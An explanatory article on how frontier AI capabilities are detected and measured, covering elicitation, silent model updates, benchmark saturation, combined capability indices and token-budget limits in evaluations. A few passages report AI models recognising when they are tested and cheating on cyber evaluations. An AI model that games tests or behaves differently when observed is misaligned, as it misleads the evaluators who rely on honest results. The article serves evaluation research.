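# Scanning for new capabilities in fast-changing AI models

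## What is capability scanning, and what does it have to keep up with?

Capability scanning is the continuing effort to find out what new AI models can do, early enough to act on the findings. It focuses mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability at a given time. The companies that develop these models do most of the scanning, but government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent research groups such as METR also do some.

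Developers train a model on an enormous body of text and other data, and then have to discover what it has learned to do, because nobody writes its abilities into it. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a 2023 discussion paper, noted that researchers and users often came across surprising abilities that pre-release tests had missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, still describes new capabilities as sometimes emerging unpredictably. It adds that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

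### The basic terms

A capability is something a model can do when it has suitable instructions, tools and computing power, whether or not it usually does it. A model that can find the security flaw in a program has that capability even if it refuses most requests to do so. The essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk* contrasts capabilities with "propensities", meaning what a model tends to do, though its definition is a practical one and doesn't draw a precise boundary between the two.

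Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, more computing power or fine-tuning (a short round of extra training on a narrow set of examples). In the classic case, just asking a model to think "step by step" made it markedly better at maths and logic problems. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Much of the skill is in deciding which failures to take seriously. In its guidelines for testers, METR (2024) distinguishes real limits on ability from "spurious" failures that have an easy fix, such as when an agent solves a problem but saves the answer in the wrong folder.

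Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A scaffold might let a model run code it has written, read the error message and try again.

An evaluation is a structured test of a model in one domain, together with the analysis of its results, such as a set of hacking exercises plus an expert's reading of the logs. A benchmark is a narrower thing, a fixed set of tasks with automatic or standard scoring that people use to compare models. GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions, is a benchmark. Usage varies between documents, which causes some confusion. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' testing bodies, calls any set of tasks an evaluation. It notes that others call that a benchmark and use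 "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole.

Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a task. Testers usually count it in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The limit they set for each task is the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the example of a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

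A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled human needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, so METR would expect it to succeed about half the time on software tasks of that length. The figure describes the difficulty of the task rather than the model's working time, and the model typically works several times faster than the human.

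A capability threshold is a preset level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the largest developers. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives a typical threshold: the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

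### Testing, scanning and monitoring

Three different activities feed the effort to notice new abilities, and they fail in different ways.

To test for a known dangerous ability, evaluators work out how a model might contribute to a particular harm, build tasks that stand in for the steps, and define success before the model arrives. In April 2026, AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through simulated attacks on computer networks, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The model completed one of the simulations, and its performance was still improving when it reached the limit, so the result is only a lower bound on its ability. This kind of testing covers only the harm it was designed around, so hacking tasks give no information about a model's ability in fraud, for example.

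Open-ended scanning looks for abilities that are not yet on anyone's list. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes two ways its experts probe a model. In one, they take it through fixed steps of a scenario, such as a specific crime. In the other, they give it only a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and see how far it gets. The second is closer to scanning, because the model chooses its own route and may use skills that the expert had not thought to ask about. This method rarely produces a simple score, and more often produces a transcript in which something odd happened, which somebody then has to assess for importance.

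Monitoring a deployed system means watching what people do with it, through usage records, user feedback and incident reports. In 2026 AISI studied 177,000 of the tools that AI agents use, to learn what tasks agents were carrying out. Monitoring has the great advantage of showing real use. But an ability that no user has tried does not appear in the records, and one that people do use can go unnoticed among an enormous number of ordinary requests.

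Testing and scanning help with that second problem. Suppose testers find that a model can break into a simulated company network, but only with a command line and tens of millions of tokens. The monitoring team can then search for accounts that combine security tools with very long sessions. Or suppose an open-ended scan finds that a model can work out where a person lives from a handful of holiday photos. Individually, these requests look harmless, and a team that does not know about the ability has no reason to pick them out. Once the team knows, it can write a filter for them, and the testers can add a proper test to their list.

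The Frontier Model Forum points out that watching earlier models in use shows which tasks a capability really helps with. This can improve the next round of assessments.

### How a model's abilities change

Capability scanning is harder because a model can change after its release. Its available abilities can change in at least seven ways, most of which don't involve a change of name.

| Change | What becomes different | The model's name |
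|---|---|---|
| New pretraining | The underlying model | Usually new |
| Further training | Skills and habits built on the same underlying model | Sometimes new, sometimes not |
| Better scaffolding | Tools, memory and repeated attempts | Unchanged |
| Larger token budgets | How long the model can work on one task | Unchanged |
| Falling prices | Who can afford long runs | Unchanged |
| Release of weights | Who can run and retrain the model, and who can watch | Unchanged |
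| Unannounced updates | Anything from the weights to the filters around them | Unchanged |

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is hard to overlook because it takes weeks or months and tens of thousands of chips or more, but it is no longer the main place to look for new capabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training and from extra computing power when models are used. Further training costs far less than pretraining, and customers can do it too where a developer offers fine-tuning as a service.

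Scaffolding is the clearest example of how a system can gain abilities while the model inside it stays the same. The UK government observed in 2023 that improving a scaffold takes little enough computing power for a wide range of people to do it. An outsider may therefore publish a new agent program that gives a six-month-old model skills its developer never tested.

Falling prices can matter even when nothing technical about the model changes. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, the simulated attack that needed 30 million tokens would cost $300 per attempt. If the price dropped to $1, an attempt would cost $30, and someone with $300 could make ten. The best result the model can achieve would be the same, but many more people could afford to reach it, and that number is what matters to anyone worried about misuse.

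A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model. Once a developer publishes them, nobody can recall the model, and users can run it unmonitored and remove its safeguards more easily. These risks extend to frontier abilities after a delay, as open-weight models catch up. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier.

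Unannounced updates are the hardest change to track. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes changes at three layers: the model itself; the system around it, including its hidden instructions, filters, tools and token budgets; and the surface through which people reach it, where a chatbot may differ from the version that software developers use. The paper's best example is the name "deepseek-chat", which DeepSeek used for ten successive releases over nineteen months. Google similarly offers a name that always leads to its latest stable Gemini model. Under such a name, a company can introduce even a newly pretrained model without a visible change.

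*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 online access points to models every hour for more than four months. It recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible next tokens, because a shift in them suggests that something behind the access point has changed. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. The published weights of these models stay the same, but the companies that host them can run them differently. Not every such shift alters what a model can do, and some may amount to a small loss of numerical precision. Still, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and advises testers to record the host as well as the version.

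A test result therefore applies to a particular version, scaffold, budget and date, and only loosely to a model name. Outsiders have trouble confirming even the version. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models and found none that lets an outsider confirm that the model it now serves is the one in its published safety evaluation. The scores are based on public documents coded by one person, so they measure what companies disclose, not how carefully those companies test in private.

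### Detection lag and its four parts

Detection lag is the time between a capability becoming available to a skilled user and the responsible institution recognising it. The lag can start at public release, later if a better scaffold appears, or earlier if the developer's staff already use the model. Testing before release aims to reduce the lag to zero, but it does not always succeed. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes that people have sometimes drawn hidden abilities out of models long after their first release.

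The lag has four parts. First, an institution waits for access beyond an ordinary account. AISI asks for a version of the model without safeguards and for the means to fine-tune it, because refusals can hide ability. Second, the institution builds a suitable test, a stage that includes any time before anyone suspects a test is needed. Third, it runs the test with adequate elicitation. Fourth, it interprets the result and reports it to someone who can act.

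The timeline below and all its numbers are invented. A company releases a model that, with a good scaffold, can write working control software for laboratory robots it has never encountered. A government institute is responsible for noticing new capabilities like this one, but it has no test for it.

| Days after release | Part | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Waiting for access | The institute arranges to use a version without safeguards |
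| 10–70 | Building a suitable test | For 25 days nobody suspects the ability; then a researcher notices a strange transcript, and the team spends 35 days writing tasks, timing human experts on them and checking the scoring |
| 70–84 | Running it with adequate elicitation | The team tries several prompts and scaffolds, then runs the full test on a large token budget |
| 84–100 | Interpreting and reporting | Reviewers look for cheating and broken tasks, and the institute briefs officials |

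Of the 100 days of lag, 60 come from not having a test ready. Running the test twice as fast would save only seven days. If the test already existed, the lag would be 40 days, and also getting access to the model 40 days before release would eliminate it.

Real durations suggest the proportions are plausible. METR already has its tasks when a new model appears. In theory its roughly 1,000 runs take about a day, but setting up access, eliciting the model's capabilities, restarting broken runs and having people review suspicious ones stretch the process to at least one or two weeks. Changing the tasks takes longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. It came out about ten months after the original, but METR surely did not spend all that time on the tasks, so the gap is only a rough indication of how long the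 changes took.

AISI designs its tests, and even drafts its reports, before it receives a model, which removes most of the 35 days spent building tests for any ability it has foreseen. But only open-ended scanning or a lucky observation shortens the 25 days before anyone suspects the ability exists.

The model may also change during testing. If the company in the example updates it on day 77 under the same name, half of the institute's runs will test the old version and half the new one, so their average won't describe either version. Where the provider offers a fixed identifier for one exact version, testers can use it to avoid at least this problem. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies, five of which document such an identifier.

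## Why do benchmark scores stop showing new abilities?

Every benchmark has a maximum score. Once the best models get close to it, their scores barely move, even if the models keep improving. This is called saturation, and it means the scores can no longer be used to tell the best models apart. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years. Developers often keep publishing the scores after that, and a reader who sees 97%, 98% and 98% for three models in a row may conclude that little has changed.

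### The same improvement at 50% and at 97%

Suppose a new model has double the old model's odds of success on a 200-question test, where odds are successes divided by failures. If the old model gets 50% right, its odds are 1 to 1. Doubling them gives 2 to 1, a score of 66.7%, or about 33 more correct answers. If the old model gets 97% right, its odds are about 32 to 1. Doubling them gives about 65 to 1, a score of 98.5%, or only about three more correct answers.

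Scores also vary by luck, so what matters is how the gap compares with the noise. For two scores p₁ and p₂ on a test of n questions, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

| Old score | New score | Gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points | 4.9 points | 3.4 |
| 97% | 98.5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | 1.0 |

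Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they call a difference real. The improvement from 50% to 66.7% is well above that threshold, while the one from 97% to 98.5% could well be luck. The noise shrinks near 100%, but the gap shrinks much more. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, the test would need about 2,400 questions to make the second improvement as clear as the first.

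(The formula treats the two scores as independent. Both models answer the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would usually do somewhat better. But the old model only failed six questions, which leaves very little to compare.)

### Which benchmarks saturate

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, February 2026, later at ICML) measures saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are indistinguishable but still far from that ceiling, the benchmark has only "stagnated", and a better kind of model may spread the scores out again. The definition doesn't use human performance, because models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from each other.

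The saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

S runs from 0 to 1 and is close to 1 when the differences between the top five models' scores are within the noise. The paper counts 0.7 and above as high saturation and 0.9 and above as very high. Some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, which would make their standard errors tiny, so the formula uses the square root of the number of questions instead. A 200-question test then counts as if it had about 14. If the best and fifth-best models on such a test scored 66.7% and 50%, S would be 0.44, or moderate. If they scored 98.5% and 97%, it would be 0.93.

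By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high. The count of 29 depends heavily on the square-root adjustment. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. In the 200-question example, the pair at the top of the scale would drop from 0.93 to 0.37. The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so some of the 29 may have stagnated rather than saturated.

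The ceiling is hard to know in practice and can be far below 100%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives two examples from hacking tests. In CyberGym, a model must crash programs using 1,507 known flaws, but about 5% of the descriptions are too vague, so Epoch AI counts 95% as full marks. ExploitGym requires a more complete attack on each of 898 flaws. Its creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow one, so Epoch AI counts 65% as full marks. Someone who didn't know this would assume that a model scoring 60% on ExploitGym had plenty of room to improve. In October 2026, Epoch AI announced an initiative to audit benchmarks (Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

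A benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant on its own, but age remained a predictor when the paper analysed all the factors together. Akhtar and colleagues suspect the cause is that developers gradually optimise their models for any fixed benchmark, but their data can't confirm this. The finding about the number of questions is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower value of S. Using more questions is still good advice for anyone designing a test, as the 200-question example shows.

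Keeping the test questions secret gave no measurable protection. This surprised many people, because secrecy is the standard defence against models memorising the answers. But developers can still make models better at that type of question, until the models get nearly all of them right. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had hidden test sets, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. Secret questions may also be worth having for other reasons. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, a paper on reasoning tests, attributes part of the rise in scores to test data that probably ended up in training data.

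Expert-written tests were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, and a few, such as ARC-AGI (a set of abstract puzzles), still separated the top models after long exposure. But the crowdsourced tests were older on average, which makes the comparison less reliable, and the paper's discussion is more cautious than its abstract, concluding only that expert design "may" help. Other popular remedies did worse. Tests with open-ended answers lasted no longer than multiple-choice ones, and multilingual tests looked durable mainly because they were newer, averaging 33 months old against 49 for English-only ones.

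These results matter for regulation because laws and safety policies may name specific benchmarks. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) warn that officials often can't update such lists as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. A rule could then require a test that every new model passes with nearly the same score.

### What the authors left out

Even when models score well below the maximum on a benchmark, it measures only what its designers thought to include. A harder version of the same test would have the same gap, so finding an ability that nobody thought of takes open-ended search. Designers are also limited to tasks they can grade and afford to develop.

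Ease of grading probably distorts coverage the most. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks often stick to tasks that are easy to score. They built a test from their own organisation's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with six newer models, and none reached the standard expected of an employee. Gaps in coverage can therefore make models look better or worse than they are.

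Harder benchmarks built to replace saturated ones can saturate quickly too. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of difficult maths problems. Claude Fable 5, which came out that June, scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. (The later score is for a revised version of the tier, so the comparison may not be exact.) The rise took roughly half a year, less time than passed between the two versions of METR's task collection.

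Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes classic reasoning tests as text-only, easy to grade, and solvable by human experts in several hours. GPQA was such a test and lasted unusually long, but it too is now saturated. The essay also cites GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can keep track of many threads in a very long text. The best scores were below 40% until Claude Mythos Preview reached 80%. One release can therefore use up about half of a benchmark's range, without the gradual rise in scores that would prompt someone to start on a replacement.

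The essay recommends dropping at least one feature of older benchmarks, for example by adding images, setting much longer tasks, accepting answers that are hard to grade, or posing problems that no human has solved. Most of these options take more time and money, though a small visual test can still be cheap. At a staff retreat, Epoch AI's team photographed the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The top models scored about 40%.

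Some newer tests of practical work can also still show improvement. On OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete simulated cyberattacks, Claude Mythos 5 scored 36.7% in June 2026. FrontierMath stopped showing improvement quickly, which is a reason not to expect either test to stay useful for long.

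### Can a combined index solve the problem?

The best counterargument is that no single benchmark has to last. If new tests keep arriving and some models are tested on both old and new ones, statisticians can combine the tests into one long scale on which the best models never reach the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works this way.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, both on the same scale, and predict the score from the distance between the two:

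score = σ( α(C − D) )

The symbol σ stands for an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope, α, is steep if a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

The equation also implies that, on a given benchmark, doubling a model's odds of success takes the same gain in capability wherever the model started. In the 200-question example, the step from 97% to 98.5% is therefore as large as a step from 50% to 66.7%, but the test can't measure it precisely at such high scores. The remedy is to give both models a harder test, on which they score somewhere in the middle.

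Overlapping results make it possible to place models that took different tests on one scale. Say model A scores 60% and model B 90% on an easy test, so B's odds of a correct answer are six times A's. On a hard test, B scores 10% and model C scores 50%, so C's odds are nine times B's. If the two tests have equal slopes, C's odds on either one should be about 54 times A's, even though A and C never took the same test. C would score almost 99% on the easy test, which would leave its successor hardly any room to improve, but the successor could still score clearly higher than C on the hard test.

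Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. They left out models with three or fewer results. The units are arbitrary, so a model's capability score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

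Decent evidence suggests that the combined scale holds more information than individual benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete. Their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the horizons (on a log scale), compared with 75% for GPQA's hardest questions alone and 62% for the median benchmark. FrontierMath alone explained 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a high correlation can easily arise by chance with so few models.

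The index also still tracks progress at the frontier. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since then the record has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 for models without this feature. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the latest jump in *The Epoch Brief*: Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. It also scored 24 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The record in June was about 162, and at 14 points a year it would have reached only about 168 by November, so Fable 5.2 arrived about five months early. This is only one model, and a typical score is uncertain by about three points either way, but the jump would not have been visible on a benchmark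 where every recent model gets 97%.

The reply is largely right about general progress, but it has two weaknesses. The less serious one is that the index still needs a supply of hard tests. A score near 0% or 100% gives the fitting procedure very little information about the model, so if every benchmark in the pool saturated, the index would too. Tests that are too hard cause a different error. Ho and colleagues suspected that their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because hardly any model had scored well on them. In late 2025, their estimates placed the hardest benchmarks, including FrontierMath's tier 4, well beyond the best models. The 88% result came about six months after the paper.

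### A narrow and dangerous skill

The more serious weakness is that a general index averages many abilities into one number, while the people who run safety tests often worry about a particular ability. The scoring method treats an unusual strength in one area as a deviation from the model's expected scores, so it has only a limited effect on the total. Lee's analysis of the index, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, describes a mild case. Astra had the highest general score at the time and scored 170 on maths, but it scored 164 on software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

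The index hardly covers some dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general pool contains almost no cybersecurity tests. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without any noticeable change in its general score. Epoch AI had to add 34 cyber benchmarks to build a separate Cyber ECI. Because the Cyber ECI's scale rises at the same overall pace as the general index, it can show that one model has jumped ahead on hacking, but not whether hacking ability in general is growing faster than ability in maths.

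In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap ahead in finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found two reasons for the apparent tie. Some of the scores came from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and many of the benchmarks were close to saturated, which left the stronger version little room to score higher.

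Newer tests left more room for scores to rise. An early version of the Cyber ECI that included them placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). These intervals are wide, but Epoch AI concluded that the advance in exploiting flaws was real and large. A combined index can therefore detect a narrow skill, provided someone has built unsaturated tests of it and run the right version of the model on them.

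No unsaturated benchmark measured how well Mythos Preview could find flaws, so Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations reported. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Much of that rise might have come from spending rather than a better model, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money behind them. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI still couldn't say how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget, which a good benchmark would have shown in April.

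### Errors in both directions

A benchmark can also give the wrong result for an ability that it does cover. For example, a clumsy scaffold or too small a token budget lowers the score. Developers can also raise the score by tuning their models to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If that's right, those models are further behind the closed ones than their index scores suggest.

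Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. If a model behaves differently as a result, its scores may not reflect how it behaves in ordinary use. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name.

Cheating is the clearest source of inflated scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model it checked had attempted to cheat in cyber evaluations. A model that cheats can appear to have an ability when it has only found a way around the task. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Less cheating is needed to mislead when a test is closer to saturation. On the 200-question test, a model at 97% would appear to have doubled its odds of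 success if it got three more questions right by cheating.

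## How does a test's compute budget hide what a model can do?

Testers have to stop a model at some point, usually when it has used up its token budget, and a task it hasn't finished by then normally counts as a failure. The score is the same whether the model had no chance of solving the task or was one step from the end.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a paper on how many tokens models need to finish an answer, treats runs that hit the token limit as missing data. It separates them from right and wrong answers because nobody knows how they would have ended. Statisticians call such runs "censored" and face the same problem in medical trials when some patients are still alive at the end.

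### A score is one point on a curve

If testers give a model 50 million tokens per task and record how many it had used when it solved each one, they can also work out its score at every smaller budget. These scores form a capability curve when plotted against the budget, and an ordinary benchmark score is one point on that curve. That point is a fair estimate of what the model can do with the tools and prompts used in the test if the curve has flattened there, but only a lower bound if the curve is still rising.

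Success rates can keep rising over a wide range of token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), they rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. AISI's example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. If that pattern held, the next 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens.

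McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, check whether a curve is still rising by looking at the last doubling of the budget:

g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

Here g is the number of points a tenfold larger budget would add if the score kept rising at that rate. They call a g below 1 weak growth. A model that scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million has a g of about 10, so 50 million was too early to stop. All ten models they checked on AISI's hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens.

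Reading a whole curve off long runs may understate what an agent could do on a small budget, because an agent that knows it has a large budget may use the early part of the run differently. In a July 2026 note on capability metrics, METR compares this to how someone who expects to work for a week plans differently from someone who expects to work for a day. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is.

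### One long attempt or many short ones

A budget of 10 million tokens allows one attempt of 10 million or ten attempts of 1 million. In a long attempt, the model has time to explore, find its mistakes and build on earlier steps. Separate attempts help when success depends partly on luck. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But if the task can't be done in under 3 million tokens, all ten short attempts will fail.

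McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones on the same total budget, and the better choice depended on the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from many fields, splitting the budget into ten attempts raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, splitting added only about 3 points, and only when the total budget was close to the largest they tried. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

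These figures count a task as solved if any of the ten attempts was right, which is useful only to someone who can tell which one that was. That helps a hacker, who can see when a break-in has worked, but not a patient given ten different diagnoses. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a model built for cybersecurity, therefore warns against comparing a best-of-several score with a single-attempt score. Its own test allows one attempt of at most five steps. That budget is tiny, but the paper discloses it, so readers can interpret the score.

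### What AISI measured

For the March study, AISI worked with the security company Irregular. Each tested models from November 2025 and earlier on some of its private hacking tasks. The limits were far above the usual ones, with AISI allowing 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowing 1,000 turns. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when given more than 10 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones.

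The study by McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, covers more subjects. They ran three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, with up to 100 tasks per benchmark. Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five attempts it was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it was told only that its answer had been saved. It could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens or began repeating itself. The researchers also reused AISI's results from two cyber tests, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

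The table compares the largest budget that published tests typically allow with the larger budget in the study. The last column gives each gain in points per tenfold increase in budget, roughly calculated from the study's averages.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
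| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks negligible, but the budget only went up by about a third. Per tenfold increase, TerminalBench was improving nearly as fast as FrontierMath, whereas SWE-Bench Pro really had almost levelled off. (All of this is approximate. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, and the gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam come with margins of 10 points or more.)

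*More compute, more capability*, AISI's later summary, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This is compatible with the small gains in the table, because it starts from the highest published limits. On software tasks, testers miss a lot by stopping at 1 million tokens but very little by stopping at 16 million.

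Readers often can't tell which kind of test they are looking at. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of benchmark results, including developers' reports and leaderboards, and 42 gave no token limit.

How a run ends can also indicate whether a larger budget would have helped. When models got no feedback, at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. More budget would probably not have helped those runs unless something had also pushed the model to try a new approach. On TerminalBench, about a third of runs used up all their tokens, so the limit may well have hidden some successes.

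### Why caps cut off the longest tasks first

Tasks that take people longer also tend to take agents more tokens. AISI compared the human time for each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. Even this minimum was higher for longer tasks, so inefficient agents can't fully explain the trend. If every task has the same token cap, a model can make a full attempt at the short tasks but is cut off partway through the long ones.

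The clearest example is "The Last Ones", AISI's name for a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert 20 hours. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps, which include stealing passwords, moving from machine to machine and finally extracting data from a protected database. No model finished the attack on less than 30 million tokens, but AISI caps its regular tracking of hacking ability at 2.5 million, a twelfth of that. None of the models that finished the attack would have done so under that cap.

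Within its limit of 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10. NIST, the US standards agency, ran the same simulation on Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. It finished once in 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached 28.5. If every test had stopped at 2.5 million tokens, none of these models would have completed the attack, and a report of full completions would have shown them all as equal. (The simulated network has no active defenders, so even a full completion doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.)

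AISI describes the relation between human time and tokens as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but its summary doesn't specify which quantity is raised to that power. Its examples fit neither reading. AISI reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human one minute and billions on one that takes a week, an increase of about a millionfold. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute. If tokens grew as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, they would rise only 230- to 2,400-fold. If human time grew as tokens to that power, tokens would rise 2,400- to 67,000-fold, which is closer but still too small. AISI lists the full analysis as forthcoming, and until it appears, the exponent isn't a reliable basis for calculating how many tokens a task needs. The comparison also covers only tasks that some agent has solved, so it leaves out any that need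 more tokens than testers have yet allowed.

### Time horizons depend on the budget

Because token caps mainly affect long tasks, they have a large effect on time horizons. For hacking, AISI put the best models' 80% time horizon at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and at about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a horizon that doubled every four months at the smaller budget would double about every two and a half months at the larger one.

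The trend becomes steeper because newer models make better use of extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues broke the improvement between generations into three parts. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, solved them more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens per solution on only four. Most of the progress was therefore on tasks that older models could not do reliably at any budget in the study, and a small token cap hides many of those.

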